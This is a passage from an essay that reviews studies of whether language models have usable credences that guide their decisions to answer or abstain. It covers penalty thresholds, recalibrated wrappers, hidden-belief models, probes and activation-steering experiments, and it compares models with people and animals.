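A preference for answering is a weak explanation for why the ten models in Wang and colleagues' study kept answering at a penalty of 100. An answer with a 10% chance of being correct has an expected score of −89.9 at that penalty, so answering would have to be worth about 90 points in itself. A model with that preference should answer almost everything, yet GPT-5-mini, one of the ten, left most SimpleQA questions unanswered when the prompt mentioned no penalty. To fit both results, the preference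 would have to vary enormously with the prompt or the subject, and a preference that varies that much does little more than redescribe the models' choices.

Some models err in the other direction and abstain too often. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* reports that when GPT-4o was 80% confident, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at an instructed threshold of only about 46%. The researchers suggest that such models treat errors as worse than instructed, but a single extra penalty doesn't fit well. By the study's fitted formula, the penalty for an error would have to be about 5 times the stated one at a confidence of 80% and about 13 times at 60%.

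### A different probability inside the model

The model might base its choices on a different probability from the one the wrapper reads. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this that makes no assumption about how the model values each outcome.

Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% probability of heart disease and, in separate conversations, diagnoses 20 of them as ill. If the 30% reflects all the information the model has about each patient, those 20 should be ill no more often than the other 80. If they are ill more often, the diagnoses carry information that the stated probability leaves out. An unusual weighting of missed cases against false alarms can't explain the difference, because it would apply equally to all 100 patients.

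Yamin and colleagues ran the test on four medical tasks with GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The models could diagnose a condition, rule it out or defer. In all 16 combinations of task and model, their choices carried information about the patient's condition beyond the stated probability. Recalibration didn't remove this information, as expected, because it can't separate patients with the same stated probability. Adding the choice to the stated probability reduced the squared error in predicting the condition by an average of only 5% to 6% for the stronger models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for Llama.

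A model's choices can add information to its stated probability even if it has only one credence, because model outputs are partly random. A stated 30% may be a noisy reading of that credence. A choice made in a separate conversation would then be a second noisy reading, and two readings predict better than one. Passing the test also proves little, because a model that reported and acted entirely at random would pass. Yamin and colleagues therefore also check that choices shift as the stated probability rises, which they clearly did in 9 of the 16 combinations. They describe passing both checks as closer to failing to refute the stated belief than to proving it.

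The credence may also change from one call to the next. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, had two models write several separate lines of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each. Differences between the lines of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. If a wrapper gets its score in one call and the model decides in another, the score may therefore reflect a credence the model no longer has. If so, the gap should shrink when the score and the decision follow the same reasoning.

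### A rule the model misapplies

A student who is 70% sure of an answer may use that credence to decide whether to answer but apply the wrong threshold, because they misjudge what a three-point penalty implies. To detect this mistake in a model, researchers have to measure two responses separately. If the penalty stays the same, a model that uses its credence should answer more often when it is more likely to be correct. Raising the penalty without changing that probability should make a model that applies the rule answer less often.

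Moon's small models chose fairly well which questions to answer, but the stated threshold hardly affected how many they answered. Something related to correctness was guiding their choices, so it goes too far to say that these models don't use their information.

Smolin and Wilder provide the most detailed evidence that models can have a usable degree of belief and still set the threshold in the wrong place. They gave nine models 500 cases on each of three questions: whether a patient had kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social-science experiment would produce the higher result. For each case, they used 3 prompts to ask for a probability in some form and 13 to ask for a decision.

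The researchers then tried to explain all 16 replies with one hidden number z between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. For each decision, they assumed that

log-odds of acting = a + b × log-odds of z,

with b positive, so that a higher z always makes acting more likely. The model is equally likely to act or not when z = 1/(1 + e^(a/b)), which serves as its actual threshold for that decision.

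For the most capable models, a single hidden number, z, inferred from some of the replies ranked the others correctly 80% to 95% of the time. Using two hidden numbers did not detectably improve the results. A single stated probability achieved more than 90% of the predictive performance of all the other replies combined, which supports the premise that a wrapper can get useful information from such models.

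The decisions came in three versions with the same payoffs. A prompt could state a threshold of 20%, offer a bet that wins 4 points or loses 1, or penalize a missed case four times as heavily as a false alarm. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra came close to the correct threshold in all three. Qwen3 32B's thresholds were further off, and the small Gemma 3 4B's were further still. Weaker models also used different thresholds for equivalent versions, often requiring a higher probability before placing a bet. Fixed values for the points can't explain that difference, but an aversion specific to betting could.

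These results don't apply directly to abstention. The thresholds ranged from 5% to 33%, whereas the difficult cases for abstention are at 75% and above. The models were also judging events in the world, and a model may be better at that than at judging its own answers.

*Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) separates the possible errors more cleanly. It gives models an explicit utility function and problems with known correct probabilities, so an observer can check the estimate and the decision independently. Moon's experiment with supplied probabilities had a similar purpose, and its result for the final OLMo 3 suggests that the problem is the decision rule.

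### Labels the model never saw

A recalibrated wrapper combines the model's score with an operator's graded answers. In the earlier *Middlemarch* example, the model's score was 0.93, but answers with that score had been right only 81% of the time, so the recalibrated score of 0.81 comes partly from the operator's knowledge. A model that answers at a threshold of 0.9 because its credence is 0.93 is overconfident, but it is using that credence exactly as the rule requires.

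To check whether labels explain the wrapper's advantage, one can use the raw score or compare the policies at matched coverage, where recalibration can't improve the ranking. Moon's wrapper lost heavily with raw P(True) at a threshold of 0.75, and at matched coverage it had no clear advantage over the models' own choices. The gap there is therefore weak evidence that the models left information unused. Wang and colleagues' wrapper moved several models from negative to positive scores on GPQA without using labels, so labels can't explain that improvement.

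### A score that isn't a belief

A wrapper's score could predict whether a model's answer is correct without being the model's credence in that answer. Similarly, a teacher may notice that a pupil who pauses before replying is usually wrong, but the pause isn't the pupil's belief about the answer.

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for calling something inside a model a belief. It should be accurate on matters the model can be expected to know. It should be coherent, so that rephrasing a statement doesn't change the result and negating it reverses the result. It should work in the same way across subjects, and the model should use it to produce its output. A wrapper's success is evidence of accuracy but provides little evidence about the other three criteria.

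Accuracy alone has misled researchers before. Azaria and Mitchell trained a probe, a small program, to tell true statements from false ones using a language model's internal activations. Such probes were more than 80% accurate on a set of common facts, but accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probes were detecting something that merely coincided with truth in the original data.

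Keeling and Street have objections to all the usual confidence scores:

- **Token probabilities** apply to words, whereas credences apply to propositions. Dividing the probability of "yes" by the total for "yes" and "no", much as P(True) does with its two letters, ignores replies such as "probably" that also express a degree of belief.
- **Agreement among samples** depends on how much randomness the user allows. With very little, ten replies will agree whatever the model's credence is.
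- **Stated confidence** varies from one reply to the next, and a model could be well calibrated just by imitating the way a well-calibrated person writes.

Researchers can test whether a model uses a representation by changing the representation and checking whether the model's behavior changes as expected. *Causal Evidence* did this with Gemma 3 27B by computing the average difference in the model's activations between high- and low-confidence questions, then adding or subtracting that difference while the model processed new questions. Abstention fell to 7% in one direction and rose to 67% in the other.

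This is strong evidence that the altered activations affect abstention, but weaker evidence that they represent a belief about the answer. The researchers defined confidence as the probability of the best answer minus the probability of abstaining, so the difference they added may include a component that directly makes the model more or less likely to abstain.

### When the model does as well as the wrapper, or better

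Equal scores wouldn't prove that a model uses credences in its own answers. It could instead abstain on the kinds of question it has learned are hard. Moon's controls suggested that a version of OLMo 3 trained to abstain did this.

A credence can be based on a sense of difficulty. Someone who usually gets questions about minor footballers wrong has a good reason to doubt their next answer about one. The two explanations make different predictions only in unusual cases, such as a question that most models get wrong but this one knows. *Causal Evidence* offers some evidence of this kind for GPT-4o. The researchers measured each question's difficulty by running it 20 times with the options reordered. The model's confidence in a single run predicted whether it would later abstain, and the question's average difficulty added very little to the prediction.

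A model can beat a wrapper without having a better private estimate, often because the wrapper is badly set. Moon's wrapper, for example, lost to the models' own decisions on PopQA at a threshold of 0.75 when its labels came from TriviaQA. A model trained for one fixed penalty, as in Mohamadi and colleagues' work, has also learned from graded answers, so its advantage may come from them.

A win for the model at matched coverage, with both policies scored on the same answers, would be more informative. It would mean that the model was choosing correct answers that the wrapper's score missed. By the reasoning of Yamin and colleagues, the model's choices would then carry information that the score lacks.

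In all four models that *Causal Evidence* analyzed, token-based confidence and verbalized confidence each helped predict abstention even when the other was known. A threshold on only one of them therefore leaves out part of what drives the model's decision. But the part left out may not improve the decision, since verbalized confidence influenced abstention even though it was worse than token-based confidence at predicting which answers were correct.

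### The two readings at their strongest

The best evidence that models lack credences that guide their actions is that their decisions to abstain depend much more on the prompt's wording than on the stakes. The models Wang and colleagues tested barely reacted to a thousandfold increase in the penalty, while one extra line in the prompt made the small models Moon tested abstain on most questions. A state that leaves choices unchanged at such different stakes is hardly a readiness to act in Ramsey's sense, and the models' plausible confidence figures could be imitation.

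Defenders of credences can reply that most of this evidence comes from small or cheap models, and that the four flagship models in Kalai and colleagues' study abstained more as the threshold rose. They can also point out that ignoring the stakes is a failure to apply the rule. Even the small models chose to answer questions they were likely to get right, which is hard to explain if nothing like a credence influenced their choices.

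Smolin and Wilder's results make the best case that models have credences but misapply thresholds. One inferred number predicted a capable model's choices even in subject areas and types of decision that Smolin and Wilder had left out when fitting their formula. Interpretationist philosophers require little more, since they hold that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if one can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) draws a weaker conclusion from similar evidence. Models' choices in simple decision problems were regular enough to predict new ones, but the researchers take this to support only a "superficial belief" tied to that kind of decision.

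Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic can accept all these predictions and still deny that they show belief. A sceptic could also object that every prompt may simply make the model respond to how ill a patient sounds. One number would then predict all its replies about that patient, but the number might only rank patients from less to more ill, and a threshold of 75% has no meaning on a scale that only ranks. Smolin and Wilder accept something close to this for the weaker models, whose degrees of belief may not be probabilities. The objection is less convincing for the strongest models, because their actual thresholds were close to the instructed ones.

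The second reading therefore has better support for capable models. Moon's small models fit a position between the two readings. They seem able to rank their answers by how likely they are to be correct, and the ranking affects what they do, but they don't place a 75% chance of being correct at a consistent point in that ranking.

### People and animals

People's choices also depart from their stated confidence. A student who is 60% sure of an answer may leave the question blank even when a wrong answer loses no more points than a right one gains, because losing a point feels worse than failing to gain one. Smolin and Wilder note that people, too, contradict themselves when someone reframes a problem, and that they turn vague beliefs into numbers imperfectly. Few observers would conclude that the student has no credence, because much of the student's other behavior, such as checking the answer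 or revising the topic, fits with being unsure. Herrmann and Levinstein wrote in 2024 that there was far less behavior of this kind to observe in models. There is now more in models that work as agents, for example when they choose whether to look something up before replying.

Animals can't report their confidence, so researchers have to infer it from their choices. In the experiments that inspired *Causal Evidence*, animals chose whether to take a test, or whether to keep waiting for a reward they would get only if they had responded correctly. An animal that declines the hard tests may sense its own uncertainty, or it may have learned which stimuli rarely lead to a reward. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need the same kind of control that Moon used to distinguish a model's judgment of its own answer from a general sense of which questions are hard.
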